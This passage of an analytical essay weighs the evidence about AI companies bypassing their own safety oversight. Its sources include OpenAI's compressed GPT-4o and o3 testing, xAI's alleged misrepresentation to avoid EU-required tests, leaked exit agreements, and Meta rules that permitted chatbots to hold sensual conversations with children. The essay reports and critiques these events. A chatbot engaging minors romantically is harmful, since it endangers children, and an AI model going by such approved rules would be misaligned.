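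OpenAI never published the evidence behind the findings. It released only the summary of the report (OODA Loop, 2024), and critics have asked to see the full document. The summary attributes the firing to a loss of trust but doesn't explain what caused that loss. WilmerHale was unusually well placed to compare Altman's account of the GPT-4 approvals with the DSB's actual decisions, but the summary doesn't show whether the firm did so or what it concluded.

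There are decent reasons to keep such a report private, since employees who criticised their chief executive to a law firm may not want him or anyone else to read what they said. But without naming any witness, OpenAI could have said publicly whether Altman gave the board false information about safety reviews.

### The exchange in The Economist

In an Economist article published two days before the podcast came out, Toner and McCauley stood by their decision to remove Altman, as Business Insider reported. They wrote that his behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. They also argued that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that governments must therefore regulate AI companies.

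Taylor and Summers replied on 30 May, pointing out that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. That fairly answers any suspicion that Altman picked his own investigators. But they also overstated the review's result. WilmerHale's finding was about "product safety or security", while their article said the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of ai safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. A false report about a safety approval is an AI safety concern, but arguably not a concern about product safety or security.

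They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported. There is no reason to doubt them, but those six months began after Altman had lost his job over a lack of candour, and a law firm was investigating him for about half of that time. Almost anyone would be forthcoming in that position, so their experience is weak evidence of what he told a different board in December 2022.

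## Resignation posts and a dismissal lawsuit

Jan Leike explained himself much faster than OpenAI's former directors did, since he had nobody to consult and no inquiry to wait for. He posted his reasons for leaving on X on Friday 17 May 2024, the same week he resigned and eleven days before Helen Toner's podcast interview came out. But his posts, like most farewell posts by safety researchers, don't describe a bypass. A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the slower route of suing in June 2026, and his complaint is much more specific than Leike's posts.

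### Leike's posts

Leike had two main complaints. Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". The Decoder quoted him as writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and at times had to fight for the computing power it needed.

Leike didn't mention a particular decision, date or document, or name anyone who had refused his team anything, so outsiders had no way to check his complaints.

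Leike knew of at least one better example. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal described Sam Altman's plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, and many OpenAI employees first heard of the plan from that article. Altman told staff that the safety teams knew about it, and Leike messaged him asking him not to falsely imply that the plan had approval. This closely resembles the story of the three GPT-4 enhancements, although no known rule required a safety team to approve a fundraising plan. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the exchange in The New Yorker in April 2026, 23 months after Leike's posts, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*.

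"he's right we have a lot more to do," Altman wrote in response to Leike, according to The Blaze, and he promised that OpenAI would do it. Altman could easily agree because Leike had not accused him of anything specific enough to deny. Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about the India test, less than three weeks later, was much harder for Microsoft to answer in such general terms.

### The computing pledge

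Journalists soon added detail to the complaint about computing power. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The New Yorker put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Leike told the magazine that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

Four days after Leike's posts, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never kept the promise, citing six people familiar with the team's work. The team got far less than 20 percent in the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then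 chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

Four people who had worked on or closely with the team later told The New Yorker that it actually got between one and two percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips.

How badly OpenAI fell short depends on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or one or two percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the team got one to two percent, it received at most a tenth of what it was due on the first reading, at most two fifths on the second, and everything due by that point on the third.

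The two percentages may also refer to different totals. The pledge covered the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the four people may have meant everything the company had later, which was presumably more. But the later total would have had to be ten times the earlier one for two percent of it to equal the 20 percent pledged.

The third reading is hard to take seriously anyway. OpenAI dissolved the team in its first year, before the schedule's larger allocations were due. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

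OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. It disputed part of the New Yorker's account. The denial follows a sentence about the company reserving its better hardware for profitable work, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI also disputes the figure of one to two percent.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a broader defence in a joint reply to Leike. They wanted to emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical work to make future models safe. That is a respectable view of how to spend a safety budget, and it might even justify dropping the pledge. But OpenAI had made the pledge publicly, so if it no longer intended to keep it, it should have told the public.

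None of this was a bypass, since the team's job was research. But a company can weaken an actual review body in the same way, by giving it too few people or chips to do its job, without breaking any rule about releases.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board fired Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, stopped working at OpenAI then, and nobody else on the team had the standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, OpenAI was already missing its target while Sutskever was on its board.

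### Brundage's farewell

Miles Brundage left on much better terms. He announced his departure on 23 October 2024, after more than six years at OpenAI, and listed Altman among the people who had given input on a draft of the announcement. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, found no overt swipes at the company in the announcement.

Brundage described corner-cutting on safety as an industry-wide problem rather than one specific to OpenAI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His one concrete complaint about OpenAI was that it had increasingly limited what he could say in published research.

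Brundage did report in the post that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team, which he led. Resignation posts are a good source for this kind of news, because the head of a team knows that it is closing, can hardly explain leaving without mentioning it, and has little reason to get it wrong. They are less likely to reveal a skipped review, since a researcher can give a good account of why they left without mentioning one.

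OpenAI replied that it was excited to follow Brundage's work. By March 2025 Brundage was less diplomatic and publicly accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to AI safety, Fortune (2025) reported. Kokotajlo's statements had changed even faster. In May 2024 he told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", which was about as general as Leike's posts, but by June he was talking about India. People who give only vague reasons when they leave may therefore have more to disclose.

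### Why the posts say so little

The most obvious reason is legal. Until OpenAI changed its exit agreements, a former employee who criticised it risked losing equity. Even without such a clause, the details of a safety review are usually confidential. A cautious person will therefore publish an opinion, such as "safety is not a priority here", and leave out inside information, such as "the board approved one of three enhancements".

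OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent work after leaving. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might make him less independent or make him appear so. His worry was justified, because an independent researcher who wants to study a company's unreleased models has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that company.

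Someone who writes a resignation post after leaving can no longer look up the date of a meeting or the wording of a message, and a small mistake would give the company an easy reply. An employee would need to collect evidence before leaving, as Sutskever did with his screenshots, but copying confidential records carries a serious legal risk.

Departures can still be informative in bulk. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. Departures on that scale probably had something to do with how the company treated their work. But researchers also move for ordinary reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in 2024 to focus more on safety, then moved in February 2025 to a start-up that Murati had founded. His second move does not imply that safety oversight was bypassed at Anthropic.

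### Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built tools that the company's researchers used to train and evaluate its chatbot, Grok. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI and Kim's supervisor, fired him on 15 September 2025. On 9 June 2026, Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California state court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal, among other claims.

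*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by Kim's law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out the allegations. Kim says he warned colleagues repeatedly that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that it treated racial groups differently. Ba allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless". In August 2025 Kim sent the legal department a written report on discrimination by the model. On 12 September he briefed Musk, and three days later Ba fired him, in the week he was due to present the work to the company's leaders. Most of xAI's safety team then left, according to the complaint, though it doesn't name them or quote their reasons.

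Two of the allegations describe something close to a bypass of safety oversight. In July 2025, Ba resisted building guardrails into the forthcoming Grok 4, despite advice from Kim and others. In August, during the release of Grok Code 1, he allegedly misrepresented aspects of the model to avoid testing required by EU law, and Musk eventually had to intervene.

The August episode is the more serious of the two because it involves a false account given to avoid a test. If it happened, the public learned of it about ten months later, much sooner than it learned about the missing approval in India. But the complaint describes it in only three sentences, which don't explain what Ba misrepresented or to whom, whether xAI ran the tests after Musk stepped in, or how Kim knows about any of this. The complaint also doesn't name any body at xAI that had to approve a release.

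Elsewhere the complaint is detailed. It names seven people whom Kim warned, including Musk, and describes Kim's walk on the evening of his dismissal from his desk on the second floor to an interview room on the first. It includes this detail because a defendant in California can ask the court to throw out a complaint that doesn't state enough facts to support a legal claim.

Federal courts similarly require specific allegations, while resignation posts don't have to meet that requirement. Daily Journal reported that Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI, while allowing xAI to amend it, because "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself".

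To win his retaliation claim, Kim needs to show that he reported conduct he reasonably believed was illegal and that xAI fired him for it. The facts he had to supply were therefore mainly about his warnings and his dismissal. He doesn't need to prove that xAI evaded a test. The complaint doesn't list the EU episode among its examples of his warnings under that claim, so a court could rule entirely in his favour without deciding whether it happened.

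xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, in a report that ran as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). On 16 October 2026 Kim repeated his main claims at a New York City Council hearing, which Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, covered for The Korea Daily. He added that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. That would be very relevant here, but it does not appear in the complaint, and Kang gives no date or feature.

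Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government relations for SpaceX, told the council that she did not know about the dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed this was a lie. Castillo Madrid could easily have been telling the truth, although the suit had been public for four months and SpaceX might have prepared her for the question. Kang mentions no ruling in the case. The complaint contains no sworn statement from Kim, so for now it is weaker evidence than its detail suggests.

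### The leavers' motives

People who quit over safety are a skewed sample of a company's staff, because someone who thinks safety deserves more money is more likely to leave and more likely to see bad faith in an ordinary budget cut. Many also end up at competitors. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati founded their own companies.

Kim has several interests in the outcome. He wants damages, partly for equity that he says xAI fired him to avoid paying, and he sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market launch. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit co-founded by xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, had announced Kim as its president a week before he sued (*CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026). Hendrycks is probably Kim's most important witness because, according to the complaint, he argued with Ba over the dismissal that same night.

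These are good reasons to discount the leavers' general judgments. Whether OpenAI neglected safety depends on how much safety work one thinks is enough, and Leike's standards were probably higher than Altman's. The same reasons are much weaker grounds for doubting a specific claim, such as that the team never got close to 20 percent. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, so they hadn't left.

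Later evidence has borne out several accounts by people who left, though documentary evidence is limited. Microsoft conceded that it had tested GPT-4 in India. Altman acknowledged the equity clause in the exit agreements after Vox reported it. According to Tech Brew, he also conceded in The New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, which is at least consistent with what Leike wrote about priorities.

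The only evidence for the complaint about computing power is witness accounts, and the four people who spoke to The New Yorker may be among the six who spoke to Kahn. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing the team's share of each quarterly budget from July 2023 to May 2024.

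## Leaked documents and unnamed insiders

On 17 May 2024, the day Jan Leike posted his reasons for leaving OpenAI, Vox published an article explaining why so few former employees had criticised the company before. OpenAI had been making them choose between keeping their shares and keeping their right to criticise it. Over the next two years, reporters obtained more internal documents from OpenAI and Meta and quoted many unnamed insiders.

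### OpenAI's exit agreements

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) described an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. The agreement also barred signers from acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

Vested equity means the shares an employee has already earned under the schedule in their contract. At a start-up it often makes up most of a person's pay, and at OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars. So OpenAI was threatening to take back pay people had already earned, rather than offering them extra money for their silence.

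Five days later Vox published the papers themselves, with details of how OpenAI had applied the pressure. In two cases the company gave people seven days to sign a long and complex agreement. One former employee refused to sign the first version and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his shares and told him he would not be able to sell them. This was nearly as bad, because OpenAI was private and its staff could usually sell shares only in tender offers, occasional sales that the company arranged.

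OpenAI first told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy, but when Piper asked, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The statement may well have been true, but the threat to cancel equity could be effective even if OpenAI never carried it out.

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

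The papers make this hard to believe, though they don't quite disprove it. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing staff they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents for the company that handles employees' equity. Those documents, dated 10 April 2023, gave OpenAI several ways to take shares back.

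The provision was very unusual, and somebody must have decided to include it, even though chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Vox asked OpenAI how the provision could have been included without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported an exception for employees whom OpenAI had also promised not to disparage. This exception may matter more than it seems, because employees need bargaining power to get such a promise from a company, and those who have it tend to be senior people who know what the executives and the board decided.

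### Markov's declaration

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that Altman and other executives also took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, the day Vox published the papers. Todor Markov, a researcher who later moved to Anthropic, described what was probably the same meeting in an April 2025 declaration prepared for the court in Musk v. OpenAI. According to Futurism's retelling of the declaration, Altman told staff he had not known about the clause, and Vox published the signed documents immediately afterwards.

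*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Markov's three-page declaration accompanied a brief from twelve former employees, who argued that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit mission. In the declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying about other important things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter.

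Markov's account of what Altman told the staff is first-hand. His conclusion that Altman lied rests largely on signatures that anyone can look up in Vox, and the further inference about the charter is weaker still. He works for a competitor, but his financial interest favored OpenAI, since much of his savings was in its equity and he told Goldman that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman.

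The court never considered the declaration. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her.

### How much silence the clause explains

The exit agreements help to explain why bypasses took so long to become public, though they were not a bypass themselves, since no oversight body is known to have had a say over them. Kwon acknowledged that the equity provision dated from 2019, so it was in force throughout the India test and the dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements. Anyone who left OpenAI knowing about either had to weigh disclosing it against keeping their shares. It was probably no coincidence that Daniel Kokotajlo, who first told the public about the missing approval in India, had refused to sign.

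The provision stayed hidden for about five years, longer than the India test did. Almost everyone who knew its terms had either signed a promise not to mention them or still worked for OpenAI.

Few former employees came forward with specific stories after May 2024, which suggests that the clause was not the main thing keeping people quiet. Kokotajlo did so within two weeks, but he had never signed the agreement. Others complained mostly about the agreements themselves, including to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Former employees still had duties of confidentiality, and many held shares they could sell only with OpenAI's cooperation. There may also have been few other bypasses to report.

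### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to meet it. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework.

The Post relied on three people who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and also said, "We basically failed at the process."

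OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the launch had been stressful for the company's teams but that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process". A representative of the preparedness team, who also asked for anonymity, confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took place in one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but thought a week had been enough.

Some of his details make the episode look better. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did practice runs in the weeks before and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fallback plan makes the party invitation less damning, because OpenAI could expect to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests found. But the plan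 was useful only if a week was long enough to find something alarming.

He also said the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, which means OpenAI shortened the review as well as the tests. This is the closest the story comes to a bypass, but the Post did not report how many days the group had, what it recommended, or whether any member objected. No one in the article cited a rule that set a minimum time, so this looks like a rushed review rather than a bypass.

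The employees who complained were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety protocol as an afterthought. They had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were not accusing the company of releasing a dangerous model. Rosie Campbell later made much the same argument about the India test.

One former employee, the research engineer William Saunders, criticised OpenAI's testing under his own name. On a podcast, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February 2024, so he could not have seen the GPT-4o test week from the inside. His account makes the story more plausible but doesn't confirm it, and the best confirmation came from an OpenAI representative.

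### Days for o3

Held also told the Post that OpenAI would allocate more time in future. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given testers just days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* that GPT-4 had received six months of testing and that one current tester called the new pace "reckless". They were testing o3, which OpenAI released a few days later.

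The contrast between six months of testing and a few days is striking but a little unfair. GPT-4's six months presumably came before its release in March 2023, so they probably overlapped with the test in India, and a long testing period is much less useful if a partner deploys the model partway through. Testers can also do more in a day than they used to. OpenAI credited automation, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

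Two other complaints in the report concern how OpenAI ran the tests. The first is about fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised data. Testers can use it to find out how dangerous a model would become if someone deliberately trained it to help with, say, biological weapons. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models.

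Outsiders could partly check this. As The Decoder pointed out, OpenAI's safety report for a smaller model, o3-mini, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Leaving the tests out was a bypass only if OpenAI's commitment was a condition for release rather than a general promise.

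The second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model, and then kept developing them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, which could well be true, but outsiders had no way to compare them.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, supported the complaint about time. It wrote that it had "relatively little time" to test o3 before release, and less than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR could describe only its own access, not OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

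If the shortened testing of o3 was a bypass at all, it became public about as quickly as possible. The Post's article on GPT-4o appeared two months after that model's launch, while the Financial Times published its article before o3 came out, and OpenAI still released o3.

### Automated reviews at Meta

In May 2025, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal*, they wrote that the company would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Most of these assessments were for new features and changes to its apps rather than for new AI models.

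Meta previously needed approval from human assessors before it could send an update to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and requirements. The team itself then confirms that it has met the requirements. Humans still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product teams decide when to ask for a manual review.

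Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But according to the documents, it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Meta may have later decided against this, or it may regard some questions in those areas as low-risk.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta assesses its product teams partly on how quickly they launch products, so the teams have a reason to see few risks in their own work.

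A launch without human review would have been a bypass under Meta's old rules, but the new rules often allow it. So an outsider who counts only broken rules will think better of a company that loosens its rules than of one that keeps strict rules and occasionally breaks them.

Meta is less free to loosen its privacy rules, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires it to review products for privacy risks. The company said it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. That spending doesn't establish whether an instant decision based on a questionnaire satisfies the agreement.

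### A harmful rule that reviewers approved

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, in a report that Global News also ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules filled more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. They allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

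The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. Anyone testing the chatbots could have discovered this, but not whether it was a malfunction or something Meta had permitted. Deepa Gupta had been in a similar position with Sydney in India. The leaked Meta document showed that reviewers had approved the behavior.

When a reporter asked about the document, Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that it was genuine and called the passages on children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", even though several departments had approved them. The reviewers may have signed off on the 200 pages without reading every example, or they may have read the passages and accepted them.

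Meta removed the passages after it received Reuters' questions. But Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter that Meta did not revise the rules until the Reuters report made them public. In both accounts, Meta acted in response to outside scrutiny.

This was a failure of oversight but not a bypass, because the reviewers approved the rules and Meta followed their decision. Someone who searched only for skipped reviews would have missed it, although the rules were arguably worse than anything known to have come out of the India test.

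Simon Willison, a software developer, called the report "grim" but regretted that such documents are confidential. Willison (2025) considers them some of the best documentation of how these systems are likely to behave.

### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reportedly interviewed more than 100 people. They also drew on internal memos compiled by OpenAI staff including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), Farrow and Marantz said the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of OpenAI's directors took the memos as proof that Altman could not be trusted with such an important job.

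The memos' claims are allegations. Documents written at the time are usually better evidence than memories from years later, but a memo of this kind mainly shows what its author believed and was willing to write down. Both men fell out with Altman and went on to found competing companies. That doesn't make them wrong, and people who thought their chief executive was deceiving them would be unlikely to stay on good terms with him.

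Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, before the DSB existed, so the notes he made there could show a pattern in how Altman treated his colleagues, but they can't be first-hand evidence of what happened to the GPT-4 reviews. Sutskever, whose memo became an exhibit in the Musk case, was still at OpenAI during those reviews.

The investigation's reporting on the reviews mostly added detail and names to stories that were already public, such as Kokotajlo's account of the India test. Jacob Hilton, who supported that account, and Leike both let the magazine name them, so readers could consider their jobs and interests. Readers can't do the same for the four unnamed people who estimated the Superalignment team's share of computing power.

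### Weighing papers against unnamed witnesses

A genuine document is better evidence of what a company wrote and who approved it than of what happened next. OpenAI's contracts put people's equity at risk, but the company said it had never cancelled any, and nobody has produced a case in which it did. Stone conceded that Meta enforced its chatbot rules inconsistently, so the rules alone would not have shown how its chatbots behaved.

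Whoever leaks documents also chooses which ones to leak. Vox reproduced key documents, so readers could check the wording and signatures. NPR and Reuters mainly described and quoted the documents they obtained, so their readers also depended on the reporters' selection. An email withdrawing a plan, or a later version of a rule, could change what a leaked page means.

Unnamed witnesses can describe things that nobody writes down, such as pressure to meet a deadline. They are also more likely than documents to reveal a skipped review, because a review that never happened has no minutes. The leaked documents from OpenAI and Meta contain contracts, plans and rules, while both reports of rushed testing at OpenAI came from people's accounts.

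A report with eight sources isn't necessarily much stronger than one with three, however, because the eight may be members of one team who heard the same complaint at the same meeting. "Familiar with the matter" can describe someone who ran the tests or someone who heard about them secondhand, and readers don't know which, though reporters usually do. Unhappy employees are probably also more likely to call a reporter than those who thought a week of testing was enough.

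Companies respond differently to leaked documents and unnamed insiders. They can hardly deny a document that carries their executives' signatures, so they tend to disown it. Altman said he hadn't known about the clause, and Meta said its passages were an error. When the evidence comes from unnamed staff, a company can concede the facts and dispute what they mean, as OpenAI did when it agreed that the GPT-4o tests took a week but insisted that this was enough. It can't easily question the motives of a critic whose name it doesn't know, which is a disadvantage if the critic is wrong. But it holds the records that could prove the critic wrong, and the critic may no longer have them.

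Leaked documents also seem to bring faster changes than unnamed insiders do, at least when the company would be embarrassed to defend their contents. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause within a week of Piper's first article, and Meta deleted the passages on children before Reuters published its report. But Meta defended its automated reviews, and NPR's report is not known to have changed them. After unnamed insiders complained about the testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI promised more time, but this did little to help the people who tested o3.

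## Musk v. OpenAI: depositions, exhibits and trial testimony

In Musk v. OpenAI, which the press often calls Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawyers could compel OpenAI's executives and former directors to answer questions under oath, which reporters could not do. Sworn testimony from Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley became public between late 2025 and May 2026. Much of it is about why the board fired Sam Altman, and some of it is about reviews by the DSB. The jury decided the case on other grounds, so it did not have to determine whether any of this testimony was true.

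### How a case about a charity reached the DSB

Musk first sued OpenAI in February 2024. His claims included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), the central question was whether OpenAI had deviated from its founding mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Because that mission is so broad, a lawyer can argue that almost anything the company did is relevant, including how carefully it released its models.

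A few of the oldest exhibits are about safety reviews. In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk to suggest that the two of them be the first members of a "Safety Board", which would be the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that researchers' contracts would mention this. Musk objected to other parts of the plan. It's unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted the rule.

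Altman's firing in November 2023 gave the lawyers a more direct way to ask about safety reviews. A magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence before a trial, ruled that the firing was relevant to the case, and the directors' reasons for it included what Altman had told them about those reviews.

Sutskever's lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, complained that the details had "very attenuated relevance to the termination, let alone to this lawsuit". She had a point, since a misreported review in 2023 would be weak evidence of what Altman promised Musk in 2015. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's team wanted the evidence mainly to cast doubt on Altman's credibility.

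OpenAI tried repeatedly to have the lawsuit thrown out, and if it had ended early, the public would have learned none of this from the case. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. But she offered an early trial, partly because of the public interest at stake, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The important depositions came later that year.

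### What discovery could compel

Under US federal rules, parties can obtain material through discovery only if it is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the case and not privileged. Privilege mainly protects what clients and their lawyers tell each other. Sutskever had left OpenAI in 2024 and was not a defendant, but he gave a deposition in San Francisco on 1 October 2025.

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial plain-text copy on the forum site GreaterWrong, shows how this works in practice. A few lines seem to be out of order, so the copy is better evidence of the substance than of the exact wording. One limit is that lawyers get only what they ask for. Sutskever had written a second memo, about Greg Brockman, and Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that he had never received it. Agnolucci replied that Musk's side had known about the memo and "never requested"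 it.

Journalists had already reported most of the incidents that the lawyers asked about. For example, Molo questioned Sutskever with Keach Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article in front of him, marked as an exhibit. If OpenAI had skipped a review and neither the press nor Musk's team had heard about it, the omission could easily have stayed hidden throughout the case.

Agnolucci also told Sutskever not to answer some questions. She cited privilege when Molo asked who else had copies of the Brockman memo, and privacy when he asked what Sutskever's OpenAI shares were worth. In the public pages, none of the questions she blocked was about the DSB.

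Sutskever refused to answer when asked about the value of his shares, but a text exchange revealed an estimate. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, describes the exchange, which took place in the days after the firing, when Microsoft was discussing hiring most of OpenAI's staff. Brad Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, which puts the value of those shares at about $4 billion.

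### What became public, and when

Sutskever's side marked the deposition "highly confidential" from the start. All the lawyers were bound by a protective order, a court's rule on who may see such material. Molo withdrew one question after OpenAI's lawyer said the question violated the order. Confidential material usually becomes public when one side files it with the court and the judge doesn't keep it sealed.

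Parts of Sutskever's transcript were public by early November 2025. They skip from page 132 to page 166 and from page 169 to page 300, so readers had only a fraction of what he said. A much bigger release followed in January 2026. Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, wrote on January 16 that it had come the week before. It included McCauley's deposition, more of Sutskever's, and parts of the depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

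The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The court released exhibits in batches, and the first were mostly old emails, leases, donation records and tax returns. The jury watched Murati's video deposition on 6 May and McCauley's the next day, when Rosie Campbell also testified about the India test. Sutskever and Altman testified in person the following week.

According to Fortune (2026), one exhibit that inspired many memes was a text exchange from the weekend of Altman's firing. Altman asked Murati whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

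### Sutskever's memo

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever was talking privately about Altman with the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo that became Exhibit 19. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered "termination".

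By then he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The memo is therefore closer to a case for removing Altman than to the findings of an inquiry. That doesn't make it wrong, but it is unlikely to include Altman's side.

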